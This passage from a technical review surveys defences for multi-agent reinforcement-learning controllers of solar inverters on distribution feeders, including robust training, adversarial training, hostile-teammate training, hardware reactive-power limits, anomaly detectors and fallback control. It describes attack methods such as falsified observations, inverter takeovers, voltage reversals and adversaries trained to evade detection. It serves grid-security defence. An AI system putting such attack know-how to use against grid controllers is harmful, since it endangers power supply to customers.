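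Tuning the training settings alone improved normal performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the same measures they then reported. The gains might also be smaller for disturbances outside the set of 13. Early stopping, which keeps the best policy found during training instead of the last one, raised robustness by 14%. This gain is probably overstated too, because some of it comes from selecting policies partly by their robustness. Early stopping still takes little extra effort and is worth doing, provided that the final test uses disturbances that were not used in the selection.

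### Penalizing sensitivity to observations

A more direct approach is to change the training objective. The simplest version discourages large shifts in a policy's action when its observation changes slightly. Chung and Zhang describe such a method by Yang, Liu and Wu, designed for solar inverters that share volt-var control. Each agent uses attention to identify the other agents that matter most, and a penalty limits how far its distribution of actions may shift when its observation is slightly falsified.

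ERNIE, a general-purpose method from Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, uses the same idea. It trains the agents to minimize

usual training loss + λ · Σᵢ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( πᵢ(oᵢ + δ), πᵢ(oᵢ) ) ]

Here D measures the difference between two outputs of the policy, E is an average over the observations met in training, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each update has three steps:

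1. Take an observation from training and search for the false change δ, within the budget ε, that alters the policy's output most. The search starts from a small change and improves it a few times by following the slope of the network.
2. Measure how far the output moved, and add that distance, times λ, to the training loss.
3. Adjust the policy's weights to reduce the total.

The first step searches for the same thing as the single-agent attack of Dai and colleagues, whose gradient-leveling defense is another way of penalizing sensitivity. ERNIE also accounts for how the worst δ will change when it adjusts the weights, which made training more stable in Bukharin and colleagues' tests.

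They also prove a bound. If the policy's action probabilities change by at most L per unit of change in the observation, then false observations within ε can change the total discounted reward by at most

2·L·ε / (1 − γ)²

The bound supports the principle but guarantees little in practice. It assumes that each reward is between −1 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total reward lies between −100 and 100, and the bound is 20,000·L·ε. Unless L·ε is below 0.01, the bound is at least as wide as that range. The theorem also applies only to agents with a finite set of actions, whereas an inverter's action is continuous.

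The experimental evidence comes from fields other than voltage control. In a simulated road network with four agents controlling traffic lights, ERNIE kept a steadier reward than ordinary training when the researchers changed the speed of the cars, the traffic flow or the layout, or added noise to the observations. In four simple games, it matched or outperformed MADDPG at every noise level. Training with plain random noise was less effective than ERNIE, as it helped against random noise but did badly when the researchers changed the speed of the cars.

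Bukharin and colleagues report that ERNIE improved robustness without making the agents less efficient. In two disturbed versions of the traffic task, one with changed car speeds and one with noisy observations, its best result over ten training runs was about as good as that of ordinary training, and its worst results were better. Neither test measures how much performance ERNIE loses in normal operation. On a feeder, as with gradient leveling, the penalty may also weaken the response to real voltage errors. The weight λ controls this trade-off, and the right value for inverters has to be measured.

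Li and colleagues also applied ERNIE in their benchmark study and found that better training settings raised its robustness by 66% over the default settings. Both versions used ERNIE, so the comparison shows how much the settings matter but does not isolate the benefit of the penalty.

### Smoothness and takeovers

A smoothness penalty does not restrain an inverter that an adversary has taken over, because the inverter's trained policy no longer chooses its actions, but it may still change how the honest inverters respond. In the earlier calculation for an inverter that sets its reactive power directly from its voltage, reducing the loop gain from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the worst peak from 5 times the direct effect to 2 times, but raises the error left by a steady disturbance from 0.56 to 0.67 of its direct effect. The penalty therefore tends to reduce amplification. However, it is averaged over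 training observations, so it discourages steep responses without ruling them out, and stability-constrained policies are safer in this respect.

Bukharin and colleagues also developed a version for hostile actions, ERNIE-A. It works on the critic instead of the policy. At each training step, it looks for the change to one agent's action that would alter the critic's estimate Q most, and adds the square of that change to the loss:

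penalty = max over a′ of ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) )²

where a′ differs from the joint action a in the choice of one agent, or of a few. The aim is a team whose success doesn't hinge on any single member. When the researchers replaced the action of a randomly chosen agent with a harmful one 3% or 5% of the time, agents trained this way kept a higher reward than the two methods they compared it with.

That is a mild test compared with a takeover, since 5% of a 240-step benchmark episode is 12 steps, or 36 minutes out of 12 hours. The penalty could also make the critic's estimates less accurate if it forces the critic to rate a large inverter as unimportant, because an inverter's rating and position on the feeder determine how much it can move the voltage, and training can't change either. The penalty would help if it led the agents to share the work so that each mattered less, but nobody seems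 to have tested whether inverters would respond this way.

### Training on false data

Instead of penalizing sensitivity, designers can put false observations into the training itself and let the controller learn from the results. Chung and Zhang did this with the single controller on a 123-bus feeder whose response to attacks they had measured. The controller learns a score Q(s, a) for each action a in state s and picks the action with the highest score. In ordinary training, it moves that score towards

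r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. In adversarial training, a false version of the next state, s′ + η, takes the place of s′. The change η can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u., and an attack program chooses it to steer the controller towards the action with the lowest score.

Strong false data early in training can make learning unstable or lead the controller to adapt too closely to the attack. Chung and Zhang therefore trained the controller normally for the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes, then attacked it in about half of the remaining episodes. They trained one controller against the fast gradient sign method and another against projected gradient descent, the more refined attack, and tested each against both. Every row covers 50 simulated days.

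| Training | Attack in the test | Reward under attack | Voltage violations | Equipment switches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fast gradient sign | −23.34 | 3,000 | – |
| Ordinary | Projected gradient | −19.96 | 5,437 | – |
| Fast gradient sign | Fast gradient sign | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| Projected gradient | Fast gradient sign | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
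| Projected gradient | Projected gradient | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

Training against the stronger attack eliminated violations under both attacks, while training against the weaker one left 257 violations under the stronger one. Designers should therefore train against the stronger attack if they have the extra computing power it requires.

Both new controllers also did better than the ordinary one on true readings, but the ordinary one was weak and may have needed longer or better training. A fair estimate of any loss of performance in normal operation would require comparing them with an ordinary controller that already performs well. Switching is another possible drawback, because it wears out tap changers and capacitor banks. The controller trained on projected gradient descent switched equipment about 40% more often under the unfamiliar attack than under the familiar one.

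The controller may have achieved zero violations by learning to rely on the inputs that the attack left alone, which were the batteries' state of charge and the previous settings of the equipment. The voltage readings were almost useless for deciding whether a bus was within its limits, because with errors of 0.1 p.u., a reading of 1.00 could come from a true voltage anywhere between 0.90 and 1.10. The test days came from three load profiles that Chung and Zhang scaled up or down by at most 20%, so a nearly fixed daily schedule might have been good enough. A controller that followed one would be almost immune to false voltages but also slow to respond to a real fault. Testing the same controllers without an attack, on a day with an unusual change in load, would help show whether they respond to real voltage changes.

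The attacks may also have failed even though the controller is still vulnerable. Both use the gradient of the controller's network to find harmful readings. Training can flatten that gradient around familiar observations but leave harmful observations further away, where these attacks miss them. Lin and colleagues' StarCraft experiment showed how much a weak search can understate the danger. A trained adversary, like the one Shereen and colleagues used in their microgrid, would be a stricter test because it doesn't depend on the controller's gradient.

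Chung and Zhang's method doesn't cover a takeover, because their adversary changes only what the controller reads, not what an inverter does. The feeder also has only one controller, so there are no honest agents to respond to a compromised one.

### Training with a hostile teammate

Designers can prepare honest agents for a takeover by including one in training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, developed a method in which any agent may be hostile and the others don't know which. In computing, a "Byzantine" component may fail in any way, including deliberately harmful ones.

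At the start of each training episode, the method labels every agent cooperative or hostile, with at most one hostile agent. An adversarial policy controls the hostile agent's actions for the whole episode and learns to reduce the team's reward. The cooperative agents must act on what they can observe, so each one estimates the probability that each teammate is hostile. A separate neural network calculates this estimate, called a belief, from the agent's past observations and actions. During training, the designer knows which agent is hostile and can correct the network's mistakes.

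Some made-up figures show how a belief works. Suppose an inverter agent starts with a 5% belief that its neighbour is hostile, and then observes the neighbour injecting at full power although the voltage is already high. If a hostile neighbour would do this 80% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81

A second, independent observation of the same kind would raise the belief to 99.7%.

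The honest agents then choose their policies π to maximize

E[ min over the adversary's policies of V(s, θ) ]

where θ is the assignment of types, V is the expected total of future rewards, and the average E runs over θ according to the agent's current belief. In words, each agent assumes that a hostile teammate will do its worst, but gives that possibility only as much weight as the evidence supports.

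Older methods use a fixed probability in place of the belief, so each agent has to learn a single trade-off that it applies whether or not a neighbour is compromised. In the earlier example of two inverters correcting a voltage that is 0.02 p.u. too high, the solution that uses the least reactive power is for inverter A to absorb 0.5 MVAR while B stays idle. If B always did half of the correction in case A was compromised, the two would need 0.58 MVAR in total, 17% more. If B can recognize when A is compromised, it can stay idle until it is needed.

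### What the method achieved

Li and colleagues tested the method, which builds on MAPPO, on a small matrix game, a four-player food-gathering game, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. In each, they trained an adversary against the finished team and had it control each agent in turn. The method came close to the highest reward the team could still achieve with a hostile member, and did about as well as a version whose agents were told who was hostile. With no hostile agent, it performed about as well as MAPPO.

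Agents with beliefs earned more reward than agents trained with the other methods, by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in the food game and 25.45% in StarCraft. These figures are averages over several kinds of attack, including random actions, false observations and adversaries trained on other teams. Replays help explain the StarCraft result. Under other training methods, the hostile marine drew teammates away from the fight, or moved forward as if to help, so that two damaged marines retreated and left a third exposed. Agents with beliefs kept concentrating their fire and covered for each other.

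The method worked against false observations even though its training included none. Another method, designed for false observations, failed when an agent was taken over. Li and colleagues argue that false observations do harm only through the actions they cause, so agents prepared for any bad action are also prepared for false observations. This agrees with the earlier finding that the worst takeover of an agent is at least as harmful as the worst false observation fed to it.

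The later benchmark study by Li and colleagues, which has the same lead author, gives this method as an example of the reverse, in which training against bad actions left policies vulnerable to false observations. The two accounts may describe different situations. Training with a hostile teammate teaches the other agents to cope when one agent acts badly for any reason, but it does not stop a misled agent from acting badly. It should therefore help much less when false data reaches many agents at once. A designer concerned about a shared collection point for measurements would also want a smoothness penalty or adversarial training.

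### Limits for inverters

Beliefs take time to form, and the theoretical guarantee that the method does at least as well as one with fixed probabilities holds as time goes to infinity, when the belief has settled on the truth. On a feeder, an adversary can do harm in a single step by reversing a steady output, and the resulting peak comes before any honest agent has evidence of hostility. If a neighbour's earlier behaviour has already raised an agent's belief that it is hostile, the agent can prepare by cancelling less of the neighbour's contribution. As with limited inverter capacity, this lowers the peak after a reversal but leaves part of the steady error uncorrected. An adversary that behaves normally until the reversal gives no such warning.

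Larger networks make the training harder. If the 38 agents of the 322-bus network take equal turns being hostile, each is hostile in at most one episode in 38. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* that if several agents may be hostile together, the number of combinations grows exponentially. To avoid working through them, they add a penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

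MARTA, the method in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, selects which failures agents face in training. One component learns when and where a failure would be most disruptive, and another produces the faulty behaviour. This selection is meant to avoid constant or random failures, which can make agents too cautious. On a feeder, it could concentrate training on large inverters far from the substation at times when voltages are already near a limit. MARTA improved robustness in traffic, robot, pursuit and StarCraft tasks. Lee and colleagues trained teams against an attack they designed, which disables one agent and then those most likely to help it. They report that this significantly improved robustness. Their method would suit a feeder where an intruder might reach several neighbouring inverters.

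None of these hostile-teammate methods has a published test on voltage control, though Li and colleagues list power grids among their plans for future work. The nearest equivalent is a method by Roberts and colleagues, described in Chung and Zhang's review of earlier research. It defends against an adversary who alters the voltage-control settings of some solar and battery inverters to unbalance the feeder. A learned agent restores the balance by adjusting the droop settings of the remaining inverters. These honest inverters follow droop rules, so the agent that adjusts them is the only learned part of the defense.

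Testing the Bayesian-game method on the Active Voltage Control benchmark would require few changes to the simulator. In each training episode, an adversary could control one inverter over its full physical range while the other agents learn to respond. The test should include the run with the honest agents' outputs held fixed, to measure amplification, and normal days with no adversary, to measure any increase in reactive power and losses.

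## Power limits, detection and correction around the learned controllers

Robust training can improve the policies, but it can't restrain an inverter whose policy an adversary has replaced. Other protections work outside the policies. Hardware can limit an inverter's reactive power, agents can monitor each other for odd behaviour, uncompromised inverters can counteract a disturbance, and an operator can switch the feeder to a simpler control rule.

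### A limit that the adversary cannot change

A limit on reactive power works from the start of an attack, even before anyone notices it. The limit must be out of the adversary's reach, so a setting in the same software as the policy offers little protection. Ju and Lin suggest building the limit into specialized circuits that are harder to compromise.

The same limit also restricts an honest inverter. If it is too tight, the feeder can't hold its voltages on an ordinary day. Ju and Lin therefore treat the choice of limits as an optimization problem. Let wⱼ be the width of inverter j's permitted range, from the most it may absorb to the most it may inject. The operator assumes that an adversary could compromise any M inverters, and chooses the ranges that make δ as small as possible, where

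Σ X_cj·wⱼ ≤ δ, summing over the compromised inverters j

must hold for every possible set of M inverters and every protected bus c. Here δ is the largest voltage disturbance the adversary can add. The formula uses the full width of each range because a reversal doubles the direct effect.

This formula alone would shrink every range to zero, so Ju and Lin add a requirement for normal operation. For every solar output in a stated set, some choice of reactive outputs within the ranges must keep every voltage within ΔV of 1 p.u. The worst voltage error during an attack is then ΔV + δ.

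The number of possible sets grows quickly, reaching 8,436 with 38 inverters and M = 3. Ju and Lin avoid checking them all by giving each inverter an equal share of the permitted disturbance, so that X_cj·wⱼ ≤ δ/M. They also assume that the reactive outputs follow a linear function of the conditions on the feeder. Together, these steps make the task a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. On a 34-node feeder with three compromised inverters, the equal shares gave almost exactly the same result as checking every set. The equal shares also make the best ranges independent of M, so the operator can solve the problem once for a single inverter and multiply δ by the number that might be compromised.

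### How much solar uncertainty the limits allow

Ju and Lin applied the method to the 34-node feeder with ΔV set to 0.1 p.u. The table shows how much uncertainty in solar output the feeder can handle if the adversary can add at most another 0.1 p.u.

| Compromised inverters | Tolerable uncertainty per bus | Solar output this covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 600 kW | 0 to 1,200 kW |
| 2 | about 400 kW | 0 to 800 kW |
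| 3 | about 300 kW | 0 to 600 kW |

An operator who wants protection against three compromised inverters instead of one can therefore tolerate only about half as much solar uncertainty. These limits are lenient because they allow a total error of 0.2 p.u., four times the usual margin. The feeder would tolerate less with the usual margin of 0.05 p.u. The linear model is also unreliable as far from nominal as 0.2 p.u.

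The calculation also protects only the two buses with the largest loads. An inverter on a branch that shares little of its route with either of them may get a wide range, even though it could badly disturb nearby buses. A utility would presumably want to protect every bus, which would narrow some of the ranges.

Ranges can be wider near the substation because an inverter there shares only a short path with the protected buses. Suppose the operator of the 16-bus feeder wants no single inverter to disturb bus 13 by more than 0.02 p.u., even with a reversal. The inverter at bus 1 shares one line segment with bus 13 and could have a range of about ±1,960 kVAR, while the inverter at bus 13 shares all 13 segments and could have only ±150 kVAR. Both could then move the voltage at bus 13 by the same amount, because an inverter at bus 1, even an honest one, needs 13 times as much reactive power to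 have the same effect there.

A simpler limit would help on the Active Voltage Control benchmark, where an inverter's reactive power range almost doubles at night. If hardware held a unit with 1 MW of panels to its full-sun limit of 0.53 MVAR at all hours, its greatest direct effect on voltage in the earlier example would fall from 0.064 to 0.035 p.u. However, the inverter could provide less voltage support after sunset on winter evenings, when demand is heavy.

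### Predicting what a neighbour will do

A limit reduces the harm but doesn't show which inverter is causing it. Agents might find out by comparing each neighbour's actions with what its policy would normally do. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a second neural network that predicts a teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. If the teammate keeps choosing actions that the network predicted were unlikely, the agent raises an alarm. The detector monitors only the teammate's actions, so it doesn't need to know whether the adversary falsified the teammate's observations or took over its actions.

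That version handles a short list of possible actions, whereas an inverter's action is a continuous number. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions. The network now predicts an average action μ and a standard deviation σ. For an agent with a single output, such as an inverter, the score for an action a is

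z = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²)

If the neighbour behaves as predicted, z averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The detector keeps a running total of how far the scores fall below that average:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + (−0.5 − z)/0.71 − w)

The allowance w keeps ordinary variation from building up in C. The agent raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. It also keeps a similar total for scores that are too high, which would reveal a neighbour whose actions fit the prediction suspiciously well.

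Suppose that, in the earlier example of a solar unit lowering a high voltage, the unit's neighbours expect an action of −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and w is 0.5. An adversary who takes over the unit and injects at +0.8 adds about 137 to the detector's total in one step. False observations that shift the action by 0.1 add only about 0.2 per step on average, and would add nothing on average if w were 0.75, a value the researchers used in one game. A detector of this kind should therefore catch a crude takeover almost at once, but could miss small false readings indefinitely.

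### Detection rates, delays and false alarms

Neither detector has a published test on a power grid. The evidence comes from games and simulated robots. Performance is usually measured by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

In the tests with discrete actions, the AUC ranged from 0.979 to 1 for takeovers and from 0.873 to 0.999 for false observations. The table shows results for continuous actions in two of the four tasks, one with five walking robots carrying a package and one with ten pistons moving a ball.

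| Attack on one agent | Robots: team reward | Robots: AUC | Pistons: team reward | Pistons: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | – | 228.6 | – |
| Takeover trained to do harm | −107.6 | 0.996 | 83.1 | 0.999 |
| Takeover also trained to avoid detection | −89.6 | 0.954 | 139.3 | 0.876 |
| Random actions | −75.6 | 0.995 | 202.1 | 0.997 |
| Small shifts in the action | −42.7 | 0.674 | 215.1 | 0.581 |

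In Kazari and colleagues' experiments, the most harmful attack was easy to detect in all four tasks, but some moderately harmful ones were not. Small shifts did little damage in the piston task, but in the robot task they did about a third as much as the worst attack and were detected with an AUC of only 0.674. In World Comm, a pursuit game, random actions did two-thirds of the worst attack's damage and were detected with an AUC of 0.677. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection.

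The discrete version failed more clearly in a food-gathering game, where Kazari and colleagues trained an adversary that did as much harm as an unrestricted takeover while the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. They suggest that the agents may observe too little in common to predict one another, or that the task may need such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. Exact cooperation should matter less on a feeder, where reactive power from different inverters adds up. The lack of shared observations could be a problem for agents that measure only their own voltage.

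Detection was fast where it worked. In the continuous tasks, agents detected the most harmful attacks in fewer than five steps, with very few false alarms. In a ten-unit StarCraft battle of up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average when the attack started with the battle, and around 20 when it started later. Five steps on the voltage control benchmark would take 15 minutes, and a reversal does its worst damage in the first step. A detector could therefore stop repeated reversals but probably not the first one.

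A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If each of the 38 agents on the largest benchmark network had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as compromised in each half-day episode, the operator would receive about five false alarms a week.

The agents also need data on their neighbours' actions. Checking their own observations for anomalies is a poor substitute. In two of the continuous tasks, such a detector had an AUC of only 0.61 and 0.55 against the most harmful attack. Benchmark agents receive their neighbours' reactive outputs, but each region has so few agents that some inverters may have no other agent monitoring them. The reported outputs could also be false. Ju and Lin assume that an adversary who compromises an inverter also controls the meter at its bus.

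### Testing devices with small secret changes

Voltages measured at other buses are harder to falsify, because the adversary would have to compromise those meters as well. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, use them to check that devices and meters are behaving properly. A virtual power plant is a group of small generators, batteries or other devices that one operator runs together. In their method, which they published in October 2026, the operator makes small secret changes ΔP and ΔQ to the active and reactive power of some devices, and looks for the expected response at others:

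ΔV = x_p·ΔP + x_q·ΔQ + noise

The coefficients serve the same purpose as entries in the sensitivity matrices R and X, but the operator estimates them from earlier responses and doesn't need a map of the feeder. If the voltages don't show the expected pattern, someone may have altered a command, falsified a reading or blocked the data.

On the 16-bus feeder, a change of 10 kVAR at bus 14 moves the voltage at bus 13 by only about 0.0007 p.u., which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide. The detector therefore compares a sequence of voltage changes with the expected sequence. A learned policy sets the size of the secret changes, using a running estimate of how the adversary behaves.

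Algikar and colleagues tested how well the method identifies which of three attack types is under way. They report macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the attack types and equals 1 for perfect identification. On a 123-bus feeder with 62 devices, their best version scored about 0.70 to 0.72, and random secret changes scored 0.50 to 0.52. On a 13-bus feeder with seven devices, their best version scored 0.65 to 0.71 and random changes scored 0.61 to 0.67, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Learning to choose the changes therefore seems worthwhile mainly on the larger feeder.

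These scores measure how well the method tells attacks apart, not how often it raises a false alarm on a normal day. The tests left out coordinated attacks on several devices, and Algikar and colleagues expect the method to perform worse after sudden changes in demand or the feeder's layout. The method raises an alarm but doesn't correct the voltage.

### Ignoring extreme values from neighbours

Agents that share data can also protect themselves without identifying which neighbours are hostile. A common rule is to ignore the F highest and F lowest values received, where F is the number of hostile neighbours the agent is designed to tolerate. If five neighbours report 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.03 and 1.15, an agent with F = 1 ignores 1.01 and 1.15 and uses the other three. A single false value can then do only limited damage, because the agent uses it only if it lies within the range of the honest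 ones.

The rule needs many communication links. In a chain, each agent has at most two neighbours, so with F = 1 it would discard everything it receives. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (2016) describes the necessary connections with a property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group includes an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. This prevents two groups from settling on different values because each relies mainly on its own members. A (2F + 1)-robust network can tolerate up to F hostile neighbours around each agent.

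For F = 1, the network must be 3-robust, which takes at least five agents. Shereen's microgrid had only four generators, so it could not have met this condition even if each had communicated with all the others. A weaker condition is enough when only one agent in the whole network is hostile. *Resilient Communication Scheme for Distributed Decision of Interconnecting Networks of Microgrids* (2022) also sets a connectivity condition, for controllers that estimate the total supply and critical demand of several microgrids.

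In microgrids, a few leading agents often pass a voltage reference to the rest. *Distributed Resilient Secondary Control for Microgrids with Attention-based Weights* (2024) adapts the condition to that arrangement. At least r agents must receive the reference directly from a leader, and every group of the remaining agents must include one with at least r neighbours outside the group.

Such rules suit quantities on which the agents should agree, such as a shared reference, but voltages on a feeder differ from bus to bus. If the far end is at 0.94 p.u. and every other bus is above 0.97, such a rule discards the only reading that shows a violation. A feeder agent would do better to compare each reading with the value the line equations predict for that bus.

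Filtering messages also does nothing about the compromised inverter's own output. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) argues that among cooperating agents in general, the executed action does the damage and message screening cannot undo it. On a feeder, another inverter has to offset the compromised inverter's output by producing the opposite reactive power.

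### Correction by honest inverters

The best-developed work on correction comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, Roberts, Ngo and colleagues (2020) studied inverters that follow a volt-var curve and a volt-watt curve, which reduces active power when the voltage is high. Their adversary changes the curves of some inverters so that those inverters respond too strongly and the voltage oscillates. Ju and Lin's stability proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that voltage errors stay bounded.

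The defence is a learned controller at each honest inverter. It works in a loop:

1. A filter removes the steady part of the local voltage and measures the strength of any oscillation that remains.
2. The policy reads that measurement, its recent maximum, the available reactive capacity and its own previous action.
3. Every 35 seconds, it may shift the inverter's two curves by up to 0.05 p.u. in either direction.

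Training penalizes the controller for oscillation, changing the settings, moving away from the default curves and wasting solar power. The controller doesn't have to identify whether an attacker or a badly chosen setting caused the oscillation.

Roberts and colleagues simulated a 37-bus feeder and began the attack 200 seconds into each run. In one test, set around midday, the adversary controlled 45% of the inverter capacity at every node. Shortly after 250 seconds, the honest inverters shifted their curves and the oscillation stopped almost immediately, though customers would have had nearly a minute of oscillating voltage by then. When the compromised inverters returned to their original settings at 450 seconds, the honest ones soon did the same.

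Shifting a curve changes the inverter's reactive output and therefore the voltage. The shift probably works by moving the voltage to a point where fewer inverters are on a steep part of their curves, which lowers the loop gain. It also explains why the controller preferred shifting the curves to changing their slopes.

Oscillation is fairly easy to correct. Arnold, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies*, found that a linear policy was enough to stop it when 30% of the inverters were compromised. Attacks that unbalanced the three phases required a neural network, which reduced the largest imbalance from 3% to less than 1%. The paper's training method needed less than a third as many rounds as the one Roberts and colleagues had used. This matters to small utilities because the older method often took tens of hours to train a policy for a feeder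 with 8,500 nodes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's slides, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2021), show runs on feeders of that size with 20% of inverters compromised, and on a 123-node feeder with 40% compromised.

### When honest capacity runs out

Correction requires spare reactive capacity, which is most limited when the sun is strongest. In a second test by Roberts and colleagues, run at around 9 a.m. with 20% of capacity compromised, the uncompromised inverters stopped the oscillation without curtailing any active power. They had to curtail active power in the midday test, when 45% of capacity was compromised.

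The inverters in these tests were rated 10% above the output of their panels. For a unit with 1 MW of panels, the formula √(s² − p²) gives these capacities:

| Active power sent to the feeder | Reactive capacity |
|---|---|
| 1.0 MW | 0.46 MVAR |
| 0.8 MW | 0.75 MVAR |
| 0.5 MW | 0.98 MVAR |

At full sun, cutting solar output by a fifth raises the reactive capacity by almost two-thirds. An adversary can exploit this defence by causing disturbances that force honest owners to cut their output and lose energy, even if the voltage stays within limits.

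Simple arithmetic suggests that if all the inverters have the same capacity and 45% of them are compromised, the other 55% can cancel a steady disturbance but have only a tenth of the total capacity left for normal regulation. If more than half are compromised, the rest can't fully cancel the disturbance without curtailing generation. Arnold and colleagues assume that enough uncompromised inverters remain.

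That assumption may fail if the adversary gets in through a manufacturer. Arnold and colleagues mention that utilities in Hawaii and an inverter vendor remotely updated 800,000 inverters in one day. An operator could use remote updates to correct settings quickly, but an intruder with the same access could leave very few inverters uncompromised.

The location of the compromised inverters matters as well as their capacity. Roberts and colleagues spread the compromised capacity evenly over the nodes, so every compromised inverter had honest ones beside it. On the 16-bus feeder, cancelling the effect at bus 13 of 100 kVAR from bus 14 takes 100 kVAR from an honest inverter at bus 13, but would take about 430 kVAR from one at bus 3. If an adversary controlled most of the inverters at the far end, the feeder could run out of useful capacity long before half its inverters were compromised.

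### Falling back to a fixed local rule

When an alarm sounds, the uncompromised inverters could also switch from their learned policies to a fixed rule based on their own voltage. This removes any harm that comes through messages, regional data or a policy's unfamiliar responses. It doesn't stop a compromised inverter or help an uncompromised one whose own meter gives false readings, though a rule with a gentle slope limits how far a false reading can move the output.

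No published test seems to measure a switch from learned to fixed control during an attack, so any loss of performance has to be estimated from comparisons in normal operation. The nearest evidence on voltage limits is another of Ju and Lin's simulations of the 34-node feeder. With random solar output of up to 1,600 kW at each bus, their fixed rule kept every voltage within 10% of nominal in nearly all cases. This is reassuring about large voltage deviations, but the usual limit is 5%.

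Earlier comparisons suggest that falling back to linear or droop control would reduce performance modestly. Feng and colleagues' best linear controller took 18% to 43% more steps to restore voltages than their stable learned policies, and droop control in *PowerZooJax* had about 3% higher power losses than the learned agents. Falling back will sacrifice more performance if learned controllers improve.

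False alarms are easier to accept when falling back to droop control wastes little energy. Based on the *PowerZooJax* figures, half a day under droop control would waste about 70 kWh, which a 1 MW solar unit produces in about four minutes of full sun. An operator can therefore let a sensitive detector trigger the fallback, while requiring much stronger evidence before disconnecting a plant.

The choice of fixed rule affects the voltage during an attack. By the earlier calculation for one honest inverter, droop with a low loop gain is safer if the operator fears repeated reversals, and incremental control is better if the compromised inverter is stuck at one output.

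Switching only some of the inverters to droop control could create a new problem, because the remaining agents would be operating alongside controllers that were absent from their training. An operator should either switch all the feeder's inverters at once, with gains that keep them stable together, or train the agents alongside droop-controlled inverters.
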